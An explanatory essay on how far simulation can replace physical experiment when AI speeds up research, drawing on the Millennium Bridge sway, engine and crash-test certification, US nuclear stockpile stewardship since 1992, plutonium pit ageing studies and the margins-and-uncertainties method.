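# Can Simulation Replace Experiment When AI Accelerates Physical Science?

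## What simulation and experiment each contribute to research

Physical scientists and engineers learn how things behave mainly through experiment and simulation. In an experiment, they make or prepare something and measure what it does. In a simulation, a computer calculates how a physical system behaves from equations and measured data. Most research uses both, but a computer can often repeat a calculation a thousand times overnight with small changes each time, while a laboratory has to mix a new batch of alloy, book time on an instrument or wait for a specimen to wear out.

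This difference matters more as artificial intelligence makes expert thinking less scarce in research. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines that AI outperforms scientists at almost all the work they do on a computer, and does it sooner and for less money, and asks what would then limit scientific progress. Mathematics is an early example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after putting about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, and the slow step is now reviewing and absorbing the results. Unlike a proof, a new alloy needs laboratory work unless a simulation can predict reliably enough whether it will crack. If AI supplies almost unlimited expert thinking, how much of the time now spent on physical experiments will still be needed?

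DeBardeleben expects much of the experimental bottleneck to remain. In his imagined search for a material that survives extreme conditions, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations cut them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but only two fit the instrument schedule. Simulation does more than 99 per cent of the rejecting, yet instrument time still limits how many materials can be tested. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar view in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They argue that the cost of a new idea falls towards zero while the cost of testing it mostly does not, and that simulations should serve as filters, not as like-for-like replacements for experiments. Both papers argue from general considerations, and a laboratory that owns large facilities has some interest in concluding that facilities will become more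 valuable. How well simulation works as a filter, and for which experiments, depends on what goes into it.

### What a simulation contains

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under its crowds. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, report that up to 2,000 people were on the deck at a time. The up-and-down movement stayed within the limits the engineers had predicted, but the sideways movement grew until people held on to the balustrades.

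A simulation of such a bridge starts from known equations: Newton's laws of motion and the rule for how far a steel cable stretches under load. For a single sideways swaying motion they reduce to

$$ma + cv + kx = F$$

Here x is how far the deck has moved sideways, v is its velocity and a is its acceleration. The moving mass is m, the stiffness that pulls the deck back is k, and the damping, the friction that makes a sway die away, is c. The sideways push of the people walking is F.

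Approximations replace details that are too small or would take too much computation to model directly. The single number c represents friction in every joint and air drag, and F combines the forces from two thousand walkers into one. The model also needs inputs specific to this bridge, such as a deck weighing 2 tonnes per metre and cables under a tension of 22.5 meganewtons, about the weight of 2,300 tonnes. Some inputs come from the drawings, but others, especially the damping, must be measured. A numerical method turns all this into arithmetic by dividing the structure into small pieces and time into short steps.

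The error on the Millennium Bridge was in F. Before 2000, designers paid little attention to sideways vibration (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021, *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*). A walker pushes about a tenth as hard sideways as downwards, and designers assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would almost cancel out.

The vocabulary for judging such calculations is fairly settled, and *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (National Research Council, 2012), a study by a US advisory body, sets out most of it. *Verification* is checking that a program solves its equations correctly. For the one equation above, an engineer can check the program's answer by hand. Nobody has the exact answer for a whole bridge, so engineers test the program on simpler problems with known solutions, though passing these tests never proves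 it free of error. *Validation* is measuring how well a simulation's predictions match reality for a stated use. *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2000) informally describes verification as whether you solved the mathematical model correctly, and validation as whether you solved the correct mathematical model. It adds that the second description is misleading, because no model of a complex system is simply correct. A model has to be judged by whether its error in a particular quantity is small enough for the purpose. On its opening day, the bridge matched its design calculations vertically but not sideways. Verification would not have revealed the problem, because a program can correctly solve an equation that has the wrong F in it.

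*Calibration* is adjusting a simulation's uncertain inputs until it matches existing measurements. After the closure Arup had people walk over moving surfaces in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton University, and in July 2000 put 100 people on the bridge itself. The average sideways push per walker turned out to be proportional to the deck's own sideways velocity, or F = Kv, and the tests fixed the value of K. With N walkers all pushing alike, the equation becomes

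$$ma + (c - NK)v + kx = 0$$

so every walker takes a little away from the damping. While N is below c/K, a chance wobble dies out. Above it the wobble grows, until people can no longer walk normally. The tests therefore did more than tune an input. They put a term into the equation that the designers had left out, and no adjustment of the old inputs could have done the same.

*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and what could cause the error. Suppose the engineers know the damping only to within 20 per cent. The critical crowd, c/K, is then uncertain by 20 per cent for that reason alone, and differences in how people walk add to the uncertainty. These estimates don't account for another term missing from the model. A missing term causes *model discrepancy*, the error that remains even when every input has its true value.

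*Extrapolation* is predicting outside the range of conditions for which measurements exist. A bridge carrying nine tenths of its critical number of people looks perfectly sound, so Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warn that good behaviour under smaller crowds doesn't show what will happens at the critical number. The National Research Council gives the example of predicting how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high. If gravity is known only to accelerate the ball by between 8 and 12 metres per second per second, the answer lies anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. Timed drops from 10 to 50 metres narrow the range, and a check at 60 metres agrees well with the prediction, but the council concludes that confidence in the figure for 100 metres is still hard to quantify formally. Air resistance barely slows a bowling ball at these speeds, but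 it would slow a basketball enough to make the same procedure go wrong. A serious simulation has so many inputs that almost any new case lies outside the measured range in some respect.

A *surrogate*, a common term in work on AI, is a fast statistical or neural-network model trained to imitate a slow simulation. An engineer who wanted to try a million arrangements of the crowd might run the full bridge simulation a few hundred times and train a surrogate on the results. Because its training data would come from the simulation rather than the bridge, a surrogate trained on the original design calculations would also have missed the sway.

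### Four jobs of experiment

Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, sort experiments by purpose. Scientists run some to understand a physical process and others to build a mathematical model of it, while engineers test finished components and systems. The paper adds a fourth kind, the validation experiment, designed solely to find out how well a computer code predicts. A slightly different division works better for deciding whether simulation can replace experiment. Experiments measure inputs for simulations, check predictions, reveal effects that nobody modelled, and prove that a finished object works. The Millennium Bridge needed experiments for all four of these purposes within twenty months.

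According to *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, a model that reproduced reality perfectly would make experiments unnecessary. Real models fall short, by an amount that depends on the task, because their inputs are imprecise and their builders have misunderstood some of the physics.

Where a deeper theory exists, simulation can calculate some of the inputs that a laboratory would otherwise have to measure. Tomašev and colleagues mention battery research, where chemists use quantum-mechanical calculations to predict whether a new electrolyte will be stable. No comparable theory gives the force with which a person trying to keep their balance pushes on a moving floor. When Belykh and colleagues later simulated walkers as upside-down pendulums, the instability appeared, but its exact threshold depended on the rule for where each walker puts a foot, and that rule has to come from watching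 people.

Checking a prediction means comparing it with the world, so simulation cannot fully replace experiment for this purpose. Agreement between two programs is weak evidence if both rest on the same assumptions, and DeBardeleben makes the same point about AI models that share training data. Simulation can still make checks less frequent, because engineers may reasonably expect errors of about the size they have seen before when conditions are close to those they have already measured. On London's Millennium Footbridge, Arup tried a small number of dampers, which absorb motion much as a car's shock absorbers do. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, report that the trial agreed with the analysis, and the full scheme used 37 dampers.

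Revealing effects that nobody modelled is the hardest part of experiment to hand over to simulation. Simulations do surprise their makers, because equations have consequences that no one has worked out, but they cannot show the effect of a missing term. The term missing from the Millennium Bridge model was not entirely unknown, however. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that have swayed under walkers, including a German footbridge in a 1972 report and a Japanese one in a 1993 report. A designer who had read everything, as an AI system more or less can, might well have raised the alarm before opening day. That designer would still have needed the tests that followed the accident, because Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith found descriptions of the effect in the literature but no measurement of the force.

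Arup's engineers thought that walkers made the deck sway by falling into step with it. Belykh and colleagues argue that walkers who are out of step can start the sway, and that any falling into step is a result of it. The repair worked whichever explanation is right, because the engineers based it on the measured relation between the walkers' push and the deck's velocity.

To test the repair, 2,000 people crossed the bridge on 30 January 2002, three times at set speeds and once more or less at random. Taylor (2002), who is president of the company that made the dampers, reports a peak acceleration of 0.006 g, compared with 0.25 g before the repair (g is the acceleration of gravity). A textbook formula gives nearly the same improvement. A steady rhythmic push at a structure's natural frequency produces a sway 1/(2δ) times as large as a constant push of the same strength, where δ is the damping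 as a fraction of the level that would stop the structure oscillating at all. The dampers raised δ from 0.005 to 0.2, which cuts the factor fortyfold, from 100 to 2.5, and the measured accelerations fell about 42-fold. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula assumes a push of fixed strength, while real walkers push harder as the deck moves more. The crowd test, done before the bridge reopened, checked the bridge as built, whereas the calculation describes only the design.

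Regulators accept simulation in place of some physical tests. In the United States, a jet engine maker must show by engine tests that if the most critical fan or compressor blade breaks off at full speed, the engine will contain the damage and run for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings. *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy* (Turnberg, 2012) sets out when the Federal Aviation Administration accepts analysis instead. It does so case by case, and only for a derivative of an engine that has already passed the test. The maker must also have validated its method with predictions made before a test, not calculations made after it. Any later refinement of the model should be based on physics rather than on adjustments made to improve the answer.

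Car safety ratings follow a similar pattern. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, bases 10 of its 40 points for frontal impact on a mixture of simulation and sled tests, in which a rig jolts part of a car instead of crashing a whole one (*Crash Protection*, 2026). The other 30 points depend on full crash tests. Simulated cases can count where no sled test exists if the manufacturer has already calibrated and validated the model (Euro NCAP, 2025). So simulation can establish how a finished object performs when it closely resembles something already tested. It is also used when the full test is impossible, as in Oberkampf and Trucano's example of a full-scale containment building failing at a nuclear power plant. Confidence then has to rest on tests of the parts.

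The division of work between simulation and experiment affects *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming research and the economy. If a ten-year project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, instant thinking would shorten it only to five years. This is an *experimental bottleneck*, a limit on the pace of research set by how fast people or machines can run experiments, however much thinking is available. If simulation could also take over nine tenths of the experimental time, the project would last six months. Forecasts of takeoff therefore depend heavily on how much experimental time simulation can replace, which few fields have had reason to measure because researchers who can run an experiment usually do. Nuclear weapons laboratories are an exception. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 as a matter of policy,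 whether or not simulation was ready to replace them. It has kept its warheads in service for the 34 years since, without its laboratories' most direct test. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) is one of the public reviews of how far computing has replaced those tests.

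## How the United States has maintained its warheads without nuclear tests since 1992

The last American nuclear test took place under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. Six months earlier George Miller, a senior manager at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had told a panel of the House of Representatives that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and a third laboratory, Sandia, engineers most of the rest. Miller feared that under tighter limits the laboratories could not vouch for the weapons' reliability, and that the people who maintained them would gradually lose their expertise and judgement.

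He has since changed his mind. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) quotes his own testimony and concludes that the United States does not currently need nuclear tests to keep high confidence in its warheads. He is not neutral, since he helped to create the programme that replaced the tests and became Livermore's director in 2006, but he is one of the few insiders who have argued both sides of the question.

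The halt began in 1992 as a temporary moratorium passed by Congress. President Clinton extended it, and in 1995 his administration decided to seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. The United States and 186 other countries have signed the resulting Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty. The Senate refused to ratify it in 1999 and it has never come into force, so the halt remains a policy that each President can reconsider.

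The government replaced the tests with a programme called *stockpile stewardship*. Miller recalls that the laboratory directors of the time called it a calculated risk and did not promise success. In return, they asked for safeguards, including a formal annual review of the warheads.

### Experiments continued after the explosions stopped

Weapons designers relied heavily on computers long before 1992, but the machines were not powerful enough for a full calculation. As the National Academies explain, designers simplified the geometry and then calibrated each calculation against underground tests of that design. This worked for studying small changes, but not for anything much different from what the laboratories had already tested. After 1992 there was no new test data, yet the warheads changed as parts aged, some of the original materials went out of production, and factories changed their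 methods.

The programme therefore bought more computing power. Miller estimates that it grew ten-million-fold over thirty years, doubling every fifteen or sixteen months. At that ratio, a calculation that would have taken a machine of the early 1990s a thousand years now takes less than an hour. Livermore's El Capitan ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. The larger machines let programmers include physics that they had always known was important but had been forced to leave out, as well as the irregularities of real manufactured objects.

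The laboratories also kept experimenting. Technicians take warheads apart to look for defects, and engineers test components and old materials. X-ray machines photograph fast events inside dense objects. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Livermore, briefly brings materials to the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. Scientists run *subcritical experiments*, which can use plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction, so they don't cause a nuclear explosion.

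Thirty-four years after the United States stopped nuclear testing, its weapons programme still wants more facilities for experiments. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a start-up's fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque. Its developers want it to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade.

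Under stewardship, experiments still do two of their four jobs largely as before: measuring inputs for simulations and checking predictions. The third job is proving that the finished warhead works, and without nuclear tests, which were the most direct way to do this, experiments now prove that the parts work instead. They only partly do the fourth, which is revealing effects that nobody has modelled. Small experiments do turn up surprises, but an effect that arises only in a full nuclear explosion would now go unseen.

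Full tests, though, rarely showed why a device had behaved as it did, because they gave only a few overall quantities, such as the total energy released. When Livermore first ran two-dimensional simulations in the 1960s and compared them with real tests, energy seemed to be missing. No physicist believed that the tests had violated the conservation of energy, but decades of further explosions confirmed the mismatch without explaining it. Miller reports that the laboratories solved the puzzle during the stewardship years by combining new theory, better simulation and laboratory experiments. The explanation is classified, so outsiders have to take this success on trust. If his account is right, explosive tests exposed a discrepancy with the models, and the laboratories used other methods to find its cause.

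Maintaining the warheads without nuclear tests has cost about as much as an experimental programme. By Miller's figures, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, has $3.28 billion a year for research, testing and engineering, and the National Ignition Facility alone costs about $400 million a year to operate. In 1985 the country spent $548 million on nuclear testing, or roughly $1.65 billion in today's money. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the laboratories of 1985 also did research that the testing figure leaves out. Miller also expects newer regulations to make a revived test programme cost much more than the old one.

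### How the yearly assessment reaches the President

Each year the team responsible for a warhead presents its evaluation to the director of its laboratory. A team from the other design laboratory examines the same warhead and reports separately, and an internal "red team" looks for faults in the argument. The directors of the three laboratories then write independent assessments, which must say whether the country needs a nuclear test. The commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, also gives a judgment on this after hearing from another panel of experts. The assessments go to the President through the secretaries of energy and defence.

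According to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*, the laboratories have confirmed year after year that they see no technical reason to resume nuclear testing.

Unlike weather forecasters, the assessors can't check their judgments against a long record of outcomes, because nobody has set off a warhead to find out whether they were right. They do get frequent feedback on smaller predictions, such as how a component will behave in a non-nuclear experiment, and a run of bad misses there would be a warning. But the statement that goes to the President is about how warheads would perform if detonated, and the United States has not detonated one since 1992.

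The reviewers' independence is also limited because they all work from a single shared set of data. Miller presents this as a strength of the process. It prevents arguments about whose measurements are right, but it also makes agreement between the laboratories less reassuring, since an error in the shared data would mislead both. Miller calls the assessments the best judgement of experienced people, rather than proof, and says that this was equally true when the country was still testing.

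### Schneider's case for testing and Miller's replies

Miller was answering Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who is now an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. In *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, published in September 2025, Schneider warned that reliability was declining after more than thirty years without tests. He argued that engineers put almost nothing into service without testing the finished product, and that stewardship is mostly like putting new aircraft into service without ever having flown them. He also called the yearly certification "a quasi-political exercise" run by laboratories with vested interests, and claimed that the cost of running the laser facility for one year would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile.

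Miller first replies that nuclear tests never served the purpose Schneider describes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a product works at least 95 times in 100, an engineer needs 59 successes in 59 tries. According to Miller, the United States never tested any warhead in a single configuration often enough to draw a statistical conclusion. Nearly all the tested devices also differed from the stockpiled weapon, sometimes extensively, and each test covered only one of the many conditions a weapon might face. Experts filled the gaps with calculations, non-nuclear experiments and judgement, much as they do now.

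The United States therefore never had a statistical guarantee to give up in 1992. But a single test can expose a serious mistake, and Miller gives an example. In 1974 he joined a group working on the B77 bomb, whose design included new concepts that the design tools of the time could not handle. The bomb did not perform as expected. Miller took over the group, which designed, built and tested a replacement that worked in about four months.

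Miller uses the speed of the B77 work to argue that testing does not determine how long a weapons project takes. Projects now run for many years, and he blames the factories, the organisation and a growing reluctance to take sensible risks. Schneider blames the stewardship programme. On Miller's account, manufacturing is the slowest step, and neither more testing nor more simulation would speed it up much.

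On the comparison with aircraft, Miller notes that almost all modern aeroplanes fly as designed the first time. This supports simulation, though manufacturers still test-fly every new type. His better argument is that a refurbished warhead is not a new one. The laboratories have spent most of the past three decades extending the lives of warheads whose designs were tested before 1992, and he considers the results no more "new" than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. Aviation regulators make the same distinction when they exempt derivative engines from the broken-blade test.

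The simulations still depend on data from the old tests. Before 1992, designers often had to calibrate a program differently for two tests of closely related designs, which usually means that the adjustments are compensating for physics missing from the program. Miller reports that the same simulation can now match the tests of a broad category of warheads, often without much readjustment. No single approach can yet match the entire test record.

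The National Academies were less confident in 2023. They wrote that the programs used to design the current stockpile still depend heavily on calibration to underground tests and do not predict reliably outside the range of those tests. The programs may even become invalid if a warhead's design, manufacture or age changes. Miller's view may differ partly because he emphasises the newest programs. He still comes close to the Academies' position, since he considers the approach valid as long as changes are well grounded in the old test data and the warhead keeps a sufficient margin from failure.

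The two sides disagree less about simulation in general than about how far the warheads have changed, and will change, from those the country tested. The record since 1992 is a weaker guide to such changes, because thirty-four years of maintaining known designs cannot show how well the laboratories would do with unfamiliar ones. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) includes plans for modern designs as well as modern components. Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* quotes an official goal of at least two "novel" weapon systems. Miller says that the programme is just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones, and expects them to stay close to what is already familiar.

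Miller answers the charge of vested interests mostly by describing the review process. He says that the reviews he attended were intense and that true peers examined every assumption. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the peers work for organisations with the same funding and the same stake in the programme's success. He answers it better by recommending that Congress or the government require an extensive outside review with access to all the data, including classified data. He points out that the last such review took place in 1999.

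Miller worries more about overconfidence than about any shortage of equipment. He writes that it is the main risk for the laboratories, because the people making the judgements may not understand what they don't know. Schneider suggests a few demonstration tests, but Miller thinks these would probably work as planned and leave everyone more confident than before. People would learn humility from a large programme of difficult designs, some of which failed, but he judges that it would cost too much and that the country doesn't need it. This is an odd conclusion to his argument, because he concedes that designers learned something from frequent failure that stewardship can't fully replace.

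### How long plutonium lasts

Every American warhead contains a plutonium core, called a *pit*, which is slowly damaged by its own radioactive decay. During the Cold War, scientists had little reason to study the long-term effect. Arms Control Association's *Longer Life Seen for Warhead Pits* explains that new designs usually replaced old warheads within about 25 years. The government closed the main pit factory, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, in 1989, and warheads then began to grow older than any before them.

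Waiting is the most direct way to learn whether a pit will last a century. In 2012 the oldest pits in service were about 35 years old, so they will reach 100 around 2077. Livermore and Los Alamos began a joint study in 1997 to find out sooner.

NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (November 2006) reported that most pits would last at least 85 years, compared with an earlier estimate of 45 to 60. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the study. Its public summary, *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), found credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years for most pit types. For the others, it reported that the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already putting them in place.

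The estimate drew on three kinds of evidence. Researchers searched the records of old underground tests, which had used pits of various ages, for any sign that age had affected the results. They measured samples of old plutonium in the laboratory. They also simulated how much the weapon's performance would change as the properties of its plutonium changed with age. The laboratories judged the results by *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), their method of comparing the distance from failure with the uncertainty in that distance.

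Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The old tests provided the only direct evidence about complete devices, but their pits were young by today's standards, and nobody planned the tests to study ageing. The laboratory samples could be older, but measuring a piece of metal does not show how a warhead will perform. Only a simulation connects the two kinds of evidence, and no one can check that connection directly without a nuclear explosion.

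The researchers also aged some plutonium samples artificially to avoid waiting. *Plutonium Going Strong at 150 Years*, an article in Livermore's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, reports that in 2006 the study had natural samples up to 44 years old and artificially aged ones equivalent to 65 years old. Six years later, the natural samples were 50 years old and the artificially aged ones were equivalent to 150. The accelerated samples had gained 85 years of ageing in six years, about fourteen times the natural rate. Livermore's scientists saw no unexpected problems.

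The largest saving of time came from speeding up an experiment rather than from simulation. Accelerated ageing also makes prediction easier, because with measurements at an equivalent age of 150 years, a forecast for 100 years is no longer an extrapolation. But the artificially aged samples have to resemble naturally old plutonium in the ways that matter, and scientists can compare the two only up to the age that natural samples have reached.

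The figures of 85 and 100 years are minimum lifetimes for most pits, while 150 years is the equivalent age of the oldest artificially aged samples, so together they do not show a rising estimate of pit life. As soon as Livermore publicised the 150-year result, Los Alamos objected that plutonium ageing is only one of many things that could limit the life of a pit, and that readers could easily mistake a figure for plutonium ageing for a figure for pit life. In 2008 the secretaries of energy and defence had given 85 to 100 years as the best estimate of a pit's minimum life. In the same memo, reported in Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, they wrote that ageing still made performance uncertain and that the country must plan to replace many pits.

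Outsiders have had trouble judging these disagreements because most of the evidence is secret. In 2009 JASON reviewed the refurbishment programme and found no evidence that accumulated changes had made certification riskier. Kristensen and Oelrich, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, read this as a flat rejection of the claim that the country needed replacement warheads. NNSA replied, according to Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades*, that some findings gave a different impression when read without the full classified report. Both sides may have been honest, but the public cannot check either interpretation against the full text.

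JASON was more concerned about plutonium in its next review than in its first. Its letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, reported no impending problem for the stockpile. But experiments over the previous decade had found examples of change with age, and JASON thought the laboratories had not given the subject enough priority. It also worried that the simulations might not be valid for aged pits. A program calibrated on tests of young pits might give wrong answers for old ones, and comparing it with those tests would not reveal the errors. JASON urged more research and a prompt return to pit manufacturing, and noted that the stockpile would contain some 80-year-old pits even if manufacturing went well.

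Congress then asked for a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA released the unclassified summary on 7 August and withheld the rest. That summary, *Plutonium Aging* (JASON, 2026), concludes that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far are no reason to doubt how the weapons would perform today. It does not give a new estimate, in years, of how long the plutonium will last. Updated assessments for each weapon are due by the 2030 financial year, thirty-three years after the original study began.

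JASON asks for more experiments, including subcritical ones at a new facility where an X-ray machine called Scorpius will take the images. Construction is late, and JASON wants the first experiments there before 2030 if possible and no later than 2035. It suggests that NNSA could also get more done by widening access to its facilities and streamlining shipping. JASON calls some statistical analyses of historical data "difficult, and risky" because the people who collected the data were not looking for ageing. It wants outside experts to review such work rigorously before anyone relies on it.

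Because of this uncertainty, Congress has required NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year. Liang reports a provisional estimate of $25 billion for one of the two planned factories, in South Carolina, which NNSA expects to complete between late 2031 and mid-2035. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) object that officials are cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists do not think exists. JASON also finds no problem with the present weapons, but still wants a working factory in case a problem appears later, because a factory takes many years to build. A firm estimate of pit lifetime would save more money than most research does, but almost three decades of simulation and experiment have reduced the uncertainty without resolving it.

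### Testing and AI in 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. He did not specify the kind of test. In February 2026 two State Department officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). The head of the organisation that monitors the test ban said only that its sensors had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. One of the accusers, Christopher Yeaw, ruled out a return to giant explosions in the atmosphere and left the timing of any tests to the President (ARY News, *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*). *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that he was still defending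 preparations for explosive tests in August.

The argument for testing has shifted. In 2025 Schneider stressed the declining reliability of American warheads. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) puts the conduct of Russia and China first. He argues that even small tests help a country assess its weapons and develop new ones, so rivals who test in secret gain an advantage over a country that does not test. That could be true even if American simulations were excellent. Nobody in this public debate has pointed to a specific warhead problem that the laboratories failed to resolve without a test, so a decision to resume testing would not by itself show that simulation had failed.

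Former officials differ on what small tests would add. The American Foreign Service Association's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* reports that Jill Hruby, who ran Sandia and then NNSA, thinks they would provide extra information but that stewardship does not need the tests. Miller says that the smaller the explosion, the less useful the data. He considers the smallest tests unreasonably expensive for what they reveal and prefers subcritical experiments with good instruments.

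The same laboratories are adopting AI while this debate continues. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from Livermore and Sandia share. The company listed nuclear security among the intended uses and described it as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. That November the President launched the Genesis Mission to connect the Department of Energy's computers and scientific data to AI systems. GAO, the audit office of Congress, names AI among the technologies that may change which scientific facilities NNSA builds next. These descriptions are too broad to show how much AI contributes to assessing warheads.

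AI could plausibly help with much of stewardship. It can write and check programs, train surrogate models, search decades of paper records and suggest which experiment would settle a disagreement. But it cannot add to the record of nuclear tests, which ends in 1992, and a model trained on that record would have the same gaps. The work on plutonium is also not held up mainly by a shortage of ideas. Better software might speed up the engineering of Scorpius and the paperwork for shipping samples, but people would still have to build the machine and move the samples.

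## Judging a warhead by margins and uncertainties

Each year three laboratory directors must judge from simulations, component tests and old records whether a warhead would work. In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began to develop a common way of setting out that judgement, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which they later applied to ageing plutonium.

The laboratories had come under some pressure to be clearer. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review of the new method that NNSA had requested from JASON, says that many people in the early years of stewardship saw the laboratories' research as a "giant sandbox", because so little of it was obviously connected to problems in particular warheads. A 2003 white paper by the heads of weapons work at the two laboratories describes the method's basic idea. Experts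 draw up a "watch list" of everything critical to the warhead's working. For each item, they estimate how far it is from the point of failure and how wrong that estimate might be. They have confidence in the warhead if the distance is comfortably larger than the possible error for every item.

### A spark and its threshold

Eardley and colleagues explain the method with a petrol engine, in which a spark ignites the fuel in a cylinder. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't ignite, but above a certain strength the fuel releases nearly the same energy however strong the spark is. A graph of energy released against spark energy is therefore flat on the right and drops steeply on the left, and the steep part is called a *cliff*. The *threshold* is the spark energy at which the cylinder delivers the smallest output the designer will accept. The ignition step is called a *gate* because all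 that matters in practice is whether the cylinder passes it.

Engineers often estimate errors by assuming that a small change in an input produces a proportionate change in the output:

$$\delta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\,\delta x$$

Here x is the input, R is the output, and the fraction is the slope of the graph. The formula fails badly near a cliff. On the flat part of the graph the slope is almost zero, so the formula predicts that a weaker spark will make almost no difference. That is correct until the spark becomes too weak to keep the engine running.

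QMU deals with this by measuring the distance to the cliff. Let x₀ be the nominal spark energy, the value when everything works as designed, and let U be the uncertainty, the amount by which the real spark might fall short. With a threshold of x_th, JASON defines the *margin* M as

$$M = x_0 - U - x_{th}$$

Suppose the nominal spark energy is 100 units, the threshold is 70 and U is 10. Then M is 100 − 10 − 70 = 20, and M/U is 2. Even a spark that falls short of the nominal energy by the full 10 units exceeds the threshold by 20.

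Definitions of the margin differ in whether they subtract U, so a component's ratio can be interpreted only if the definition is known. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a review published in 2008, defines the margin as the distance between the best estimate and the threshold, which gives the same engine a margin of 30 and a ratio of 3. The Council also adds in the uncertainty of the threshold. If the true threshold could be as high as 75, the total uncertainty rises to 15 and the ratio falls to 2.

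### Why the ratio does not give the chance of failure

The ratio alone isn't enough to calculate how often an engine with a spark energy of 100 and a threshold of 70 would fail to fire. That also depends on how the errors are distributed.

If 10 units is an absolute limit on the error, the engine never fails. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold lies three standard deviations below the nominal value. The spark then falls short about 0.13 per cent of the time, or once in 740 tries. A Lorentzian distribution also has a single hump, but its tails shrink much more slowly, so large errors are far more common. With a scale of 10, the chance of failure is

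$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{30}{10}\right) \approx 0.10$$

This engine fails one time in ten, with the same nominal spark, threshold and stated uncertainty as before. To bring the failure rate back to 0.13 per cent by strengthening the spark, the designer would have to raise its nominal energy from 100 units to about 2,400.

An engineer who tried ten plugs would probably notice a true Lorentzian, because about a fifth of all sparks would miss the nominal value by more than 30 units in either direction. Rarer faults are harder to detect. Eardley and colleagues remark that a long tail is what people ordinarily call the chance that something is "broken". Suppose that 99 spark plugs in 100 follow the bell curve and the hundredth is cracked and doesn't spark at all. The engine then fails about 1.1 per cent of the time, eight times as often as the bell curve suggests. Yet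 ten randomly chosen plugs will include no cracked one about nine times in ten. The engineer must try about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

A car maker can run 300 trials, but the United States spread its roughly 1,000 underground nuclear tests over many designs and purposes. Eardley and colleagues conclude that there are too few data to establish the distributions for the nuclear parts of a warhead, and that resuming tests would not change this. The tails of those distributions were already unknown when the country stopped testing in 1992. By stopping, it gave up the occasional chance of seeing an unexpected result from the tails.

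Running more simulations does not easily fill this gap. The laboratories can repeat a calculation many times with slightly different inputs and plot the spread of the results, but the shape of the plot depends on what the analysts assumed about the inputs. In the work presented to the National Research Council, the analysts treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely. The Council could not tell what the resulting shape meant, and expected the spread to widen if the analysts varied more inputs. Simulations also begin to break down close to a cliff, as JASON's reviewers point out, which is where an accurate account of the tail matters most.

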